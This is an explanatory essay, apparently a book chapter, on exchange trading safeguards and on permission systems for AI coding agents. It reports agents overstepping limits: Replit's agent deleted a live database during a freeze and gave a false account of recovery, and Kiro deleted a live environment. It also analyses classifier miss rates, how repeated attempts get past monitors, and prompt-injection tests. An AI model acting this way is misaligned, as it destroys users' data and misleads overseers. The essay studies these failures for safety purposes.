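Exchanges have their own limits, which apply to everyone's orders. In 2013 they introduced price bands for individual stocks in response to the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the prices of many stocks collapsed for a few minutes and then recovered. Boston Beer fell from $56 to 1 cent that day and closed at $55.82, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘Clearly erroneous’ trades to be canceled after some stocks dive to pennies* (2010).

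The band extends a set percentage above and below a reference price, normally the stock's average price over the past five minutes. For shares above $3, the percentage is usually 5% for large companies and 10% for others. Cheaper shares have wider bands. In a filing published in the Federal Register (2022), NYSE gives the example of a stock at $20 with bands at $18 and $22. Nobody can buy that stock above $22 or sell it below $18 while the band is in force. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes.

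Another rule covers the whole market. If the S&P 500 index falls 7% below the previous day's close, all US share trading stops for 15 minutes, and for another 15 minutes if the fall reaches 13%. Neither halt applies after 3:25 p.m. A fall of 20% ends trading for the day, whatever the time.

Bands might have interrupted some of Knight's trading if they had existed in 2012. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% and Knight accounted for more than half of the trading volume. But a band follows the recent average price, so a price that moves slowly enough can go a long way without reaching the band's edge. Where Knight's orders barely moved the price, bands would not have stopped its trading, however many unwanted shares it bought.

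A band also depends on an accurate reference price. In another of NYSE's examples, a company merges every ten of its shares into one, so a $5 share should now be worth $50. If trading opens at $5 by mistake, the software correctly calculates a band of $4.50 to $5.50 around the wrong price, and every trade in that range passes the check.

### When an exchange cancels a trade

An exchange can cancel a completed trade that it finds "clearly erroneous". The definition in NYSE's *Rule 7.10. Clearly Erroneous Executions* covers an obvious error in any term of a trade, including the price, the number of shares or the identity of the stock. But the rule's thresholds for cancelling a trade are based only on the price, so a firm that mistakenly buys 10,000 shares instead of 100 at the market price has no claim under them.

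The rules on price bands and on cancelling trades once conflicted. In regular hours, a stock at $50 could have a band from $45 to $55, but the cancellation threshold for that price was 5%, or $52.50. A purchase at $53 could go through because it was inside the band, and the exchange could then cancel it. In 2022, US exchanges changed their rules so that trades inside the bands normally stand.

Exchanges can now review trades made in regular hours only if the security has no bands (as with warrants), the bands were unavailable, an exchange fault let the trade through outside them, the trade occurred after an official halt had begun, or an officer finds that the reference price was wrong, as in the share merger. They can still review trades made before the market opens because no bands apply then. The opening auction normally has no bands either. Bloomberg's *NYSE says certain trades to be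 cancelled after glitch at open* reports that a malfunction in January 2023 caused hundreds of stocks to start trading without an auction price, and that the exchange declared some of the trades void.

The percentages below are the minimum distance from the reference price, normally the last sale, at which NYSE finds a trade clearly erroneous.

| Last sale price or event | Regular hours, securities without bands | Early session |
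|---|---|---|
| Up to $25 | 10% | 20% |
| $25.01 to $50 | 5% | 10% |
| Above $50 | 3% | 6% |
| 5 to 19 securities within five minutes | 10% | 10% |
| 20 or more securities within five minutes | 30% | 30% |

If a security normally has bands but they were missing or failed, the threshold is the percentage that sets their width. FINRA, the brokerage industry's own regulator, applies the same percentages to trades made off the exchanges. It last amended its version of the rule, *11892. Clearly Erroneous Transactions in Exchange-Listed Securities*, in October 2022.

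Suppose a warrant last sold for $40 and a firm mistakenly buys 1,000 of them in regular hours. The threshold for cancelling the trade is a difference of 5%, or $2 per warrant. If the firm paid $42.00 each, the exchange cancels the trade and the firm loses nothing. If it paid $41.99, a difference of 4.975%, the trade stands and the firm has overpaid by $1,990. An officer may also consider other factors, such as news or a system malfunction, but Nasdaq's *Clearly Erroneous Filing* says that the exchange does not normally cancel trades short of the threshold. In the early session, the price would have to be at least $44 per warrant. If the purchase were one of many mistakes in 20 or more securities, it would have to be at least $52.

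Only a member firm of the exchange can ask for a review, so an ordinary investor depends on a broker to do it. In the EU, by comparison, a user whose post a platform removes can complain directly. The firm must file within 30 minutes of the trade and explain why the trade is an error. The exchange notifies the other party, and each side can see the other's written evidence. An exchange officer decides, usually within 30 minutes and at the latest before regular trading starts the next day. Officers can also open a review themselves, which matters in a case like Knight's because a firm that spends 45 minutes looking for a fault has missed the deadline for the first 15 minutes of trades.

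The losing side has another 30 minutes to appeal to a panel, which consists of the exchange's chief regulatory officer, or a delegate, and representatives of two member firms with no connection to either party. The panel usually decides the same day and can overturn or modify the officer's ruling. If it upholds the ruling, the firm that appealed pays $500. Either party can still take the dispute to arbitration.

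Rulings on trades that an exchange fault let through outside the bands cannot be appealed, and neither can rulings that NYSE makes jointly with other exchanges. The reason given is that so many trades are involved that the market needs a final answer immediately. The rule is confusing about trades outside the bands, because the paragraph on them provides for an appeal under another paragraph, which rules it out.

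### Which of Knight's trades the exchange cancelled

NYSE reviewed trading in 148 stocks on 1 August 2012 and cancelled trades in six, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Glitch prompts NYSE to cancel some trades in six firms' shares* (2012). It cancelled trades made between 9:30 and 10:15 at prices at least 30% from the day's opening price, according to the exchange's notice, quoted by NPR (2012). Mondo Visione's *Knight Capital trading malfunction spooks trading on New York Stock Exchange* gives the cut-off for one of the six, Wizzard Software, as $4.68, which implies an opening price of $3.60. A purchase at $4.67, 29.7% above the opening price, stood.

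Most of Knight's trades stood because their prices were not far enough from normal to be cancelled. The firm's mistake was mainly trading too many shares. It bought and sold enormous numbers of them at prices that each looked plausible, then lost money getting rid of the shares it had accumulated.

The number of stocks affected also made it harder for Knight to have its trades cancelled. An error in one stock can qualify for cancellation at 3%, 5% or 10%, but an error in 20 or more has to reach 30%. A wider malfunction involves more people who have done nothing wrong, which may justify the higher threshold even if it seems perverse to the firm that made the error.

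The 30% figure at least limited the exchange's discretion. After the 2010 crash, exchanges cancelled trades that were at least 60% away from an earlier price, a threshold they announced later that day. The rules approved in September 2010 treated events involving many stocks uniformly and gave exchanges less freedom to depart from the stated percentages. Without them, NYSE would have had to decide how much of a large broker's loss to pass on to other traders while that broker's survival was in doubt.

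### Other people's reliance on a trade

The main argument for cancelling few trades is that other people have already acted on them. Suppose a dealer sells Knight 1,000 shares at $10.50 and immediately buys 1,000 elsewhere at $10.40 to replace them, for a profit of $100. An hour later the price is back at $10.00 and the exchange cancels the sale to Knight. The dealer now has 1,000 unwanted shares that cost $10.40 and are worth $10.00, a loss of $400. The exchange could cancel the second trade as well, but the person who sold at $10.40 may have used the money to buy something else, so this could pass a loss to another person who had no part in the mistake.

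Cancelling Knight's trades would not have fully restored the market either. Knight's orders moved prices for everyone, and the SEC noted that some participants got worse prices as a result and others got better ones. Many of them were presumably trading with each other, and those trades would have remained in place.

Easy cancellation would also weaken firms' incentive to prevent errors. A firm that could undo its mistakes would ask to undo only the ones that lost money, and would have less reason to pay for a second technician or a limit that blocks orders. Traders might refuse to buy during a crash, when buyers are most needed, if they expected the exchange to cancel their purchases once prices recovered.

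On the other hand, Knight's loss was out of proportion to its mistake. The firm first estimated the loss at $440 million and said that its capital had been "severely impacted" (Popper 2012). If a large broker fails, its customers and trading partners can also suffer. Much of the money went to traders who happened to take the other side of Knight's trades. Some may have recognised a malfunctioning program and traded against it, and they have a weaker claim to protection than a dealer who simply filled an order. An exchange could in principle cancel only the trades of people who knew about the malfunction, but it can't establish within 30 minutes what thousands of traders knew.

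In Knight's case, the argument for letting the trades stand is stronger. Only Knight could have prevented the error, and a simple check of eight servers would have been enough. The firms that traded with it could not tell which of its orders were intended. A partial remedy is possible, since the two sides of a trade can agree to cancel it, and Nasdaq's *11890. Clearly Erroneous Transactions* (2022) also provides for adjustments that the exchange negotiates.

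### The price-band failure of June 2024

These arguments change when the market's own systems are at fault. On 3 June 2024, the software behind the price bands malfunctioned, and shares in Berkshire Hathaway and other companies appeared to collapse. The body that oversees the shared price feed said the problem "may have been related to a new software release", according to Fortune (2024). It went back to the previous version, which worked in this case.

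Berkshire's Class A shares, normally worth more than $600,000 each, briefly traded at $185. NYSE and other exchanges cancelled trades at or below $603,718.30 between 9:50 and 9:51, according to Longport's *NYSE responds to Berkshire Hathaway (BRK) "flash crash" incident* (2024), which relays a CNBC report. The ruling could not be appealed. Cancelling the cheapest trades was easy to justify, because nobody could reasonably believe that a share had lost more than 99.9% of its value in a minute. A buyer who had already resold the shares could still have lost money when the exchange cancelled the purchase.

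The trades that NYSE did not cancel caused the larger dispute. Customers of Interactive Brokers, a US brokerage, saw the apparent plunge and placed orders to buy. According to The Wealth Advisor, trading was paused at the time, and many of the orders went through as the price surged afterwards, some at the peak. The broker asked NYSE and other exchanges to cancel the purchases made at the highest prices. After the market closed, NYSE refused.

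Interactive Brokers (2024) said it then took over a substantial portion of the trades from its customers and claimed compensation from NYSE. The exchange denied the claims in full on 25 June. The broker put its losses at about $48 million, including losses on hedges (trades meant to offset the risk of other trades). It said it was considering legal action.

The exchange thus protected people who had sold for too little because of the malfunction, but not people who had paid too much. The rule can produce this result without anyone favouring sellers, because it depends on how far each trade was from a reference price and whether working price bands would have allowed it. A purchase made after trading resumes can therefore stand even if the price is far above what the buyer expected.

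The sellers may have relied on the expensive purchases by using the money or making further trades, which is a reason to let those purchases stand. The incentive argument is much weaker here than it was for Knight. Neither Interactive Brokers nor its customers ran the faulty software, so leaving them with the loss gives its operator no reason to test it better. The customers could have partly protected themselves by setting a maximum price on their orders, and a buyer who sees a giant company lose nearly all its value in a minute has reason to suspect an error.

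Compensation would fit such cases better than wider cancellation. The sellers would keep their trades, and whoever ran the faulty system would pay at least part of the loss. An exchange could reasonably object that unlimited liability for a single failure might bankrupt it, and that full compensation would let traders gamble on a glitch at its expense. Capping the total and paying less for orders without a maximum price would address most of these concerns.

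## Claude Code and who approves an AI agent's commands

Claude Code, a program from the AI company Anthropic, lets a language model write software and run commands on a developer's computer. Unlike Knight Capital's router, which made 4 million trades that no person had approved, it used to ask the developer before almost every change. In August 2026, Anthropic began having a second AI model make these decisions by default, citing a study in which the model blocked 89% of dangerous commands and people blocked 14%. The study gives good reason to doubt that people read the requests they approve, but weaker evidence that the model is safe enough to replace them.

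### Tool calls and five ways to authorise them

A language model only produces text. To act, it writes a *tool call*, a structured request to run a command, edit a file or contact a server. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026), a paper on agents that manage live systems, describes how a surrounding program carries out the request and returns the result, and the model then writes its next request, until the task is finished. The agent can act on everything the developer's account can reach, which may include a company's databases and cloud servers as well as its code. But each request passes through the surrounding program, which can refuse it.

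Developers rarely list everything an agent must leave alone. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) points out that an agent can therefore finish its task and still do damage by taking steps the user never approved. There are five main ways to authorise such steps.

| Method | Who or what decides | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A prompt for each action | The developer, one command at a time | Developers stop reading the prompts. |
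| Standing rules | Patterns, written in advance, that allow or deny a command | A pattern can't take account of why the agent wants to run the command. |
| A sandbox | The operating system, which limits the files and network addresses a command can reach | Each new tool or connection needs configuring. |
| No checks | The agent alone | Mistakes go straight through. |
| A second model | An AI that compares each action with what the user asked for | It misjudges some actions. |

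Claude Code offers different combinations of these as *permission modes*. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, Manual mode lets the agent read without a prompt but requires one for any other action. Plan mode lets the agent explore and propose changes, but normally blocks edits until the developer approves the plan. A mode for unattended scripts blocks anything not approved in advance, and "bypass permissions" allows nearly everything. Auto mode, introduced in March 2026, sends actions to the second model.

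A sandbox works separately from the modes, because it limits what a running command can reach. Like the fixed code at the waterworks, it enforces its limits however confident the model is. In *Auto mode for Claude Code*, a post on his software blog, Willison (2026) said he trusts such limits far more than an AI's judgement, which can vary from one run to the next. But a sandbox doesn't check whether a command does what the user wanted, so a command confined to the project folder can still delete that folder.

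Standing rules reduce the number of prompts, but they match a command's text, not its effect. Anthropic therefore doesn't treat them as a security boundary and recommends a sandbox for limits that must hold. A rule made from one decision may also be wrong for the next. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) cites a simulation in which this happened.

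### The order in which Claude Code's rules apply

In auto mode, Claude Code takes each action through a fixed sequence and stops at the first step that settles it.

1. It applies the rules that the user or the organisation has written. Deny rules come first, then rules that force a prompt, then allow rules.
2. It lets the agent read files and edit most files in the project folder. Developers can usually review and undo those edits with version control, which keeps earlier copies of the code.
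3. It sends almost everything else to the second model, which Anthropic calls the *classifier*.
4. If the classifier blocks the action, the agent receives the reason and looks for another way to do the task.

In step 1, a deny rule overrides even a more specific allow rule. A company that denies every command for its cloud provider can't make an exception for one that only lists files. This is inconvenient, but it prevents a careless allow rule from permitting a command the company has prohibited. Claude Code also sets aside allow rules broad enough to approve almost any command, because otherwise the riskiest commands would never reach the classifier.

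The classifier has its own order of precedence, set out in Anthropic's configuration guide. *Hard denials* come first. Nothing the user says in the conversation can lift them, so a loosely worded message can't authorise an action they block. The built-in hard denial covers sending code or secrets to an outside destination, and organisations can add others. A developer who wants to take a blocked action has to leave auto mode or run the command herself.

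*Soft denials* cover actions such as deploying to a live system or force-pushing, which overwrites the shared history of a project. A written exception can lift a soft denial, and so can a clear request from the user, such as "force-push this branch". A general request such as "clean up the repo" does not authorise a force-push. The user's approval normally covers one action. A developer's personal exceptions can override an organisation's soft denials, so an organisation that needs a firm limit should use a deny rule, which Claude Code applies before the classifier runs.

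The classifier also treats an instruction such as "don't push" as a reason to block. It finds these instructions by rereading the conversation each time, so an instruction can be lost when Claude Code shortens a long conversation to save space. Anthropic recommends a deny rule for any action that must be blocked every time.

The agent can't edit most of its own configuration files without a further check. The classifier also ignores any rules for it stored in the project folder, because a project downloaded from the internet could otherwise include rules that make the classifier more lenient.

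### What the classifier receives and how often it errs

The classifier relies mainly on the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published in March 2026, Claude Code withholds the agent's explanations from the classifier so that they can't influence the classifier's decision. It also withholds the results of tool calls, because a web page or file might contain hostile instructions. As a result, the classifier can't always determine where a detail came from. For example, if the agent asks to cancel a job that the user never named, the classifier can't determine whether the agent looked up the job's number or invented it.

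In the March design, a fast filter first gave a yes-or-no answer, erring towards blocking. If it flagged an action, the classifier reviewed the same evidence using step-by-step reasoning. Anthropic tested the design on its employees' ordinary tool calls, on real actions that had gone beyond what an employee wanted, and on invented attempts to leak data.

| Stage | False alarms, 10,000 ordinary calls | Misses, 52 overreaching actions | Misses, 1,000 invented leaks |
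|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

Adding the reasoning stage cut false alarms by a factor of about 20 but let through more than twice as many overreaching actions. Whether that was a good trade depends on how much harm each kind of error does. A false alarm usually leads to one retry, which is a reason to accept more of them, but a false alarm rate of 8.5% would block about one in twelve of an agent's calls.

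The 17% is uncertain because it comes from about 9 misses among 52 actions, which gives a standard 95% confidence interval of roughly 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. Armesto and Kolb's delegation envelope separates these two judgements.

*Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested auto mode on 128 deliberately ambiguous requests for routine operations work. Auto mode failed to block 81% of the actions that exceeded the user's authorisation, according to Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*. The requests were meant to be hard, so the result doesn't contradict Anthropic's 17%, but it suggests that auto mode's error rate depends heavily on how clearly people say what they want. Both tests used an earlier classifier than the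 current one.

In March, Anthropic called auto mode a substantial improvement over running no checks, but "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully approves every action. The launch announcement, Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, also recommended using it in isolated environments. By September, Anthropic's guide to the modes did not list isolation as necessary for auto mode and described a sandbox as an extra layer of defence.

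### Three blocks in a row, or twenty in total

If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code goes back to asking the developer for approval. Auto mode resumes once she approves the action in the prompt. Users can't change either limit.

This limits the total number of attempts, which the original MCAS did not do. If the classifier misses 17% of dangerous actions and each attempt is independent, an agent that makes three attempts gets at least one through with probability 1 − 0.83³, or about 43%. After ten attempts, the probability is about 84%. Real attempts are not independent, since a classifier that has caught a dangerous action once will probably catch it again. Even so, a check that is adequate for one attempt may be poor protection against an agent that keeps trying.

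The limit is weakest in unattended runs. In March, Anthropic's engineers wrote that reaching it would end such a run, because there was no one to ask. According to the November documentation, the blocked action still doesn't run, but the agent keeps working. This helps when the blocks are mistaken, since three false alarms no longer stop an overnight job. But it also removes the limit on attempts in the sessions where a person is least likely to notice them, so those sessions have a greater need for a sandbox.

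Claude Code does treat silence as refusal in other cases. If the classifier fails to return a verdict, the action does not run.

### The August 2026 study

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes the experiment behind the change. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what behaviour. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approval did no damage because only the text of the prompt had changed.

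The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands (13.6%), and the classifier blocked 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and that the testers blocked 6 that the classifier allowed. The other figures in the table follow by subtraction.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person blocked | 137 | 6 | 143 |
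| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring approval from both a person and the classifier would have raised the number of blocked commands in this study only from 937 to 943. People caught about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5% of those that it allowed. The 5% figure is based on just six commands, but it suggests that people and the classifier tend to miss the same things.

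The testers also became less likely to block dangerous commands as a session went on. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Developers call this decline *approval fatigue*. It resembles the loss of vigilance that Bainbridge described in people who monitor an automatic process, except that here the person has to press a key each time.

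In ordinary use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts. That rate alone is weak evidence that they review carelessly, because most commands are harmless and a careful reviewer might approve just as many. Anthropic's figures on how people avoid the prompts are more informative. A quarter of interactive sessions start in the mode that bypasses permissions, and about 62% of users have used that mode or told Claude Code to stop asking about a shell command. For many of these users, the realistic alternative to auto mode is no review.

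### Weaknesses in Anthropic's evidence

Anthropic commissioned the study and sells the product that performed best. The counts are specific enough to be useful, but Anthropic chose which dangerous commands to test, and a "clearly dangerous" command is easier to classify than one whose danger depends on what the user meant.

The testers also weren't working on their own code, so they had nothing to lose if a command deleted a database and less reason to know which database mattered. A developer at her own company might catch much more than 14%, but she wouldn't have an evaluator watching her. The study therefore can't show how often developers miss dangerous commands in their own work, though a gap as large as 14% to 89% probably wouldn't disappear entirely.

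The decline from 17% to 5% is probably more general, since it compares testers with other testers. It is convincing if the dangerous prompt appeared at a random point. Otherwise, the people who had already seen 50 prompts may have been the fastest clickers, who might have missed the command whenever it appeared.

Anthropic's evidence from real use is observational. The company looked at sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review, and had a model grade the harm in each. Among these flagged sessions, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a production-level harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode.

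Developers choose their mode partly based on how risky the work is, which could produce such a gap even if both modes were equally safe. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), an Anthropic article about three customers, quotes an engineer at the payroll company Gusto who switches out of auto mode and checks each call by hand when he works on production systems. If many people do the same, manual-approval sessions will contain more production-level harm because they involve production systems more often.

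The percentages are also shares of flagged sessions, not of all sessions. Suppose, as an invented example, that the safety system flags 1% of manual sessions and 3% of auto mode sessions. In 10,000 sessions of each kind, it would flag 100 manual sessions, 6.3 of them with serious harm, and 300 auto mode sessions, 7.2 of them with serious harm. Serious harm would then be slightly more common per session in auto mode. Without the real flagging rates, the comparison doesn't show which mode causes less harm overall.

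Gusto's figures have a similar problem, because false alarms alone could explain them. About 10% of its sessions since mid-May contained at least one block, which Anthropic presents as evidence that the classifier is useful. But at a false-alarm rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless calls has about a 10% chance of a block (1 − 0.996²⁶).

The work with Apollo Research, an AI safety company, is stronger in one respect, because Anthropic never had access to some of the test cases. Apollo inserted invented attacks into records of real coding sessions, Anthropic strengthened the classifier, and Apollo tested it again. The share of attacks the classifier missed fell from 12% to 7%. On the cases Anthropic had not seen, the new version caught about half of the attacks the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught.

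### OpenAI's Codex and a disputed comparison

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, combines approval modes, fixed policies and an operating-system sandbox. It has separate settings for what the agent can reach and when it must ask for approval. *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), an experiment that gave Codex and Claude Code the same research tasks, ran Codex with the sandbox set to "workspace-write" and approval set to "never", so the agent could change files in its workspace without asking anyone. The "never" setting removes the prompts but leaves the sandbox in place, which can still tightly limit the agent.

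Codex also has a mode called Auto-review, which Anthropic compared with auto mode on resistance to *prompt injection*. In this kind of attack, someone hides instructions in a web page or file so that an agent will read and obey them. Anthropic commissioned Trajectory Labs to try 72 attack scenarios ten times each.

| Agent and mode | Successful attacks |
|---|---|
| Recent Claude models, auto mode | 0% |
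| Recent Claude models, permissions bypassed | 0.09% on average |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, Auto-review | 5.83% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, Full Access | 19.03% |

Anthropic presents this as a result for auto mode, but nearly all of the difference between the companies exists without it. The Claude models resisted almost every attack with permissions bypassed, so auto mode had little left to prevent. Auto-review cut the success rate of attacks against OpenAI's model by more than two thirds, so the test is more informative about how much a reviewing model adds in Codex.

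Zero successes in 720 attempts is consistent with a true success rate of up to about 0.4% if all the attempts were independent. But the attempts were ten repetitions of each of 72 scenarios, and repetitions of the same scenario are hardly independent. If each scenario counts only once, the upper limit is about 4%.

The comparison used the versions available on 17 July 2026. Anthropic acknowledges in a footnote that OpenAI had since released a new version of Auto-review that could change the results. Trajectory Labs also connected both agents to a browser through its own software, so the test left out the protections in each company's browser extension. Willison responded that he would love to believe Anthropic had solved the problem, but wanted more independent confirmation.

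### Authority without a reason to use it

Each tester in Anthropic's study had full authority to stop the dangerous command by declining the prompt, but most approved it. *The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) provides a model that helps explain why formal authority can have so little effect.

In the model, an organisation chooses whether a person or an AI makes a decision. The AI's choices fit the organisation's aims more closely, but the person can learn more about the options if she makes the effort. She has more reason to do so when she makes the decision, because what she learns affects the outcome. The organisation may therefore give her the authority even if the AI would choose better on the same information. It may also prefer a less reliable AI, so that her effort still matters. The paper is theoretical and doesn't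 measure how people behave.

The value of the person's authority in this model comes from the effort it encourages. Permission prompts give developers the authority but very little reason to make the effort, as a simplified calculation shows. Let q be the probability that a given command is dangerous, g the increase in the chance of catching it if the developer reads carefully, L her own loss if it runs, and c the cost of reading. Careful reading is worthwhile for her only if

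**q × g × L > c**

Suppose that one command in 2,000 is dangerous, that careful reading raises the chance of catching it by 80 percentage points, and that a dangerous command would make a developer lose ten hours of work, or 36,000 seconds. The expected benefit of reading one prompt is 0.0005 × 0.8 × 36,000, or about 14 seconds. If reading and understanding a command takes 20 seconds, she is better off clicking "yes" without reading it, and telling her to be more careful doesn't change any of these quantities. If her employer bears three quarters of the loss, her expected benefit falls to less than 4 seconds.

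A good filter raises q. In March, the classifier missed 17% of dangerous actions and blocked 0.4% of safe ones. At those rates, about 9% of the actions it blocks would be dangerous, compared with 0.05% of all commands, and reading a prompt about a blocked action would be worth about 45 minutes of her time. These figures are rough because the two error rates come from different sets of actions. But they show why someone who ignores a hundred routine prompts can still respond carefully to an occasional one about a suspicious action.

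The model also implies a drawback of auto mode that Anthropic's study did not measure. A developer who no longer decides on each command has less reason to follow what the agent is doing. Vorwerck reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions in auto mode than under the previous default. When a prompt does appear, the developer may have to judge a suspicious command in the middle of work she hasn't looked at for hours. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), based on interviews and a survey of software practitioners, found that how closely people monitor an agent depends on perceived risk, trust, time and fatigue. A long run without trouble probably makes people monitor less.

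### Asking about plans

Users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission prompts. This suggests that a developer's attention is better spent on the plan than on each command that follows from it.

The calculation above helps explain the difference. If a developer spends three minutes reviewing a plan that leads to 100 commands, she spends under two seconds per command. She can also judge a plan better than individual commands, because she knows what she wanted even if she doesn't recognise every command needed to produce it. And rejecting a plan early can save her hours of useless work, which gives her a reason to read it apart from safety.

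The 39% figure calls for caution because many of those plans were presumably for the wrong feature or clumsily designed, not dangerous. A user can reject a plan for its design and still overlook a step that deletes customer data. Anthropic could test whether users catch such steps by hiding one in a plan, as it hid one dangerous command among the prompts.

A plan also can't cover what the agent does when something goes wrong. In one incident inside Anthropic, an upload to an internal drive failed, and Claude tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site instead, but auto mode blocked it. Nobody reviewing the plan would have seen that step, because the agent added it only after the upload failed. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends keeping boundaries in force when an agent changes its plan, which requires checking individual actions as well as the plan.

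The sensible division is for people to approve the goal and its limits while a sandbox and a classifier check the actions. People would then step in when an action is blocked or when the work involves important live systems, where Anthropic still recommends that they review Claude's actions themselves. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), an exploratory study of developers, proposes much the same arrangement, in which agents would confirm the goal and scope before starting, then take low-risk actions without asking, ask before risky ones and never take certain others.

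The study also recommends checkpoints that can undo an agent's other actions as well as its changes to code. People can't undo an action they don't know about, and only 20% of the developers logged or audited what their agents did. Without a log, a colleague whose files disappear from a shared server may be unable to find out which agent deleted them or who approved the deletion. Some actions can't be undone. A manager at Garner Health, another of the customers in Vorwerck's article, set auto mode not to approve e-mails and Slack messages, so a person still decides whether to send them.

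## The Replit deletion and limits given only as instructions

In July 2025, an AI agent from the software company Replit deleted a customer's live database after he had repeatedly told it to change nothing. Instructions were the only limit he could set, and the agent still had the access it needed to delete the data. In Claude Code, by contrast, a deny rule or a sandbox can stop a command whatever the model decides.

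### The deletion and the recovery

The customer, Jason Lemkin, runs SaaStr, a community for founders of business-software companies. He was *vibe coding*, which means describing an application in ordinary language and having an AI write it. Replit's agent wrote the code, ran the application and managed its database.

Lemkin had ordered a freeze on changes, and SaaStr counts eleven warnings in capital letters. After nine days of work, the agent deleted a database of 1,206 executives and at least 1,196 companies. Fortune (2025) reports that when Lemkin asked why, the agent replied that it had panicked because its queries returned nothing. That reply is weak evidence of the cause, because a language model generates explanations of its actions the same way it generates any other text, and they may not match what produced the actions.

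The agent also told Lemkin that it had destroyed every version of the database, so he could not roll it back to an earlier state. On 19 July he posted that the rollback had worked, according to The Register's *Vibe coding service Replit deleted user's production database, faked data* (2025). SaaStr treats the false claim as deception, but Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, attributed it to the agent's lack of access to the proper internal documentation, according to TechTarget. In either case, Lemkin was getting advice on reversing the damage from the agent that had caused it, and SaaStr writes that the advice nearly prevented the recovery.

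Some later accounts describe the incident as worse than the early reports do. *When AI Agents Fail, People Ask the Wrong Question About Why* (Huang, 2026) says the agent invented 4,000 user records to cover the damage. The Register lists those records as a separate error, and Lemkin had already complained about fake data before he reported the deletion.

### What the agent was told and what it could do

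At the time, Replit applications used a single database for both development and live customer data, according to a Replit blog post quoted by PulseAugur. Lemkin had not realised that the two shared a database. The agent needed to write to the database to build and test the application, so its *credentials* (the passwords, keys or tokens that a system accepts as proof that the caller may act) also let it delete the customer records.

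The freeze withdrew the agent's permission to change anything, but the agent was still technically able to make changes. Similarly, Knight Capital's unconnected limit did not stop its router from trading.

The day after the recovery, Lemkin tried to impose another freeze. The agent broke it in reply to his first message of the day, and he concluded that applications like Replit offered no way to enforce one. Enforcing a freeze would require removing the agent's write access, so that the database rejects delete commands and the file system rejects edits even if the agent misreads its instructions.

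### Replit's changes

Masad called the deletion "unacceptable" and wrote that it should never have been possible. According to NDTV, he also promised Lemkin a refund and a postmortem. Within three days, Replit had announced separate development and live databases, better tools for restoring data, agent access to internal documentation, and a planning mode. Sawers (2025) reported in October that the planning mode let users discuss a project with the agent without changing the project's code or data.

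According to Replit's current documentation, the agent cannot modify the live database. For most applications, it can read a copy that the system keeps up to date. Changes the agent makes to the structure of the development database, such as deleting a column, reach the live one only when the user publishes a new version. Replit then flags changes that could remove data and offers a test on a temporary copy. It applies the changes only after the user approves.

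This is a much better rule, because it no longer depends on the agent's obedience. Some routes to the live data remain, though:

- **Publishing.** The user has to understand the change she is approving. If the agent has renamed a column and she doesn't confirm that it is a rename, the system drops the column's data.
- **The application itself.** The published application can write to the live database, and the agent wrote the application. A faulty delete function would run with the application's credentials, not the agent's.
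- **Other databases.** A user can connect a project to a database that Replit doesn't manage. Replit's separation of its own two databases would not by itself protect that one.

Older projects also took time to move off the previous system. Under that system, copying an application copied its database connection, so the copy and the original used the same data. Replit shut down the last of these shared databases on 8 June 2026, almost 11 months after the deletion.

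Planning mode works as a freeze while it is on, though SaaStr objected that it would not truly enforce a freeze. It is also little help to someone who wants the agent to keep building one part of an application and leave another alone.

### The AWS outage and Amazon's reply

An engineer at Amazon, which had far more engineering expertise than Lemkin, also gave an agent more power than the task needed. In mid-December 2025, engineers at Amazon Web Services (AWS), the company's cloud business, let Amazon's coding agent Kiro change a live system. Four people told the Financial Times that the agent chose to "delete and recreate the environment", which led to a 13-hour interruption.

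The newspaper's sources said that AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the person using them and gave the tools that person's permissions. A second person would normally have had to approve such a change, but the engineers in this case did not need approval. The sources described an earlier disruption involving another Amazon tool in similar terms.

Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". The interruption affected one service, which customers use to examine their AWS costs, in one of 39 regions. Amazon said that no customer had asked about it and that the same thing could have happened with any developer tool or a manual action. It called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* quotes the company as saying that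 the engineer had "broader permissions than expected" and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default.

The two accounts are compatible, because the engineer's permissions made the deletion possible and the agent decided to attempt it. Amazon's version is more useful for preventing a repeat, since a company can set permissions exactly, unlike a model's judgement. It is less convincing as a reason to leave AI out of the explanation. An engineer who can delete a live system may know from experience not to do so for a small repair, so permissions that are safe for her may be too broad for an agent working on her behalf.

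After the incident, AWS made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. Fortune (2026) reports that an internal Amazon document cited "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", but that the reference disappeared before the meeting where staff were to discuss it. Amazon says that only one of those incidents involved AI and that AI did not cause it.

### An email agent that kept deleting

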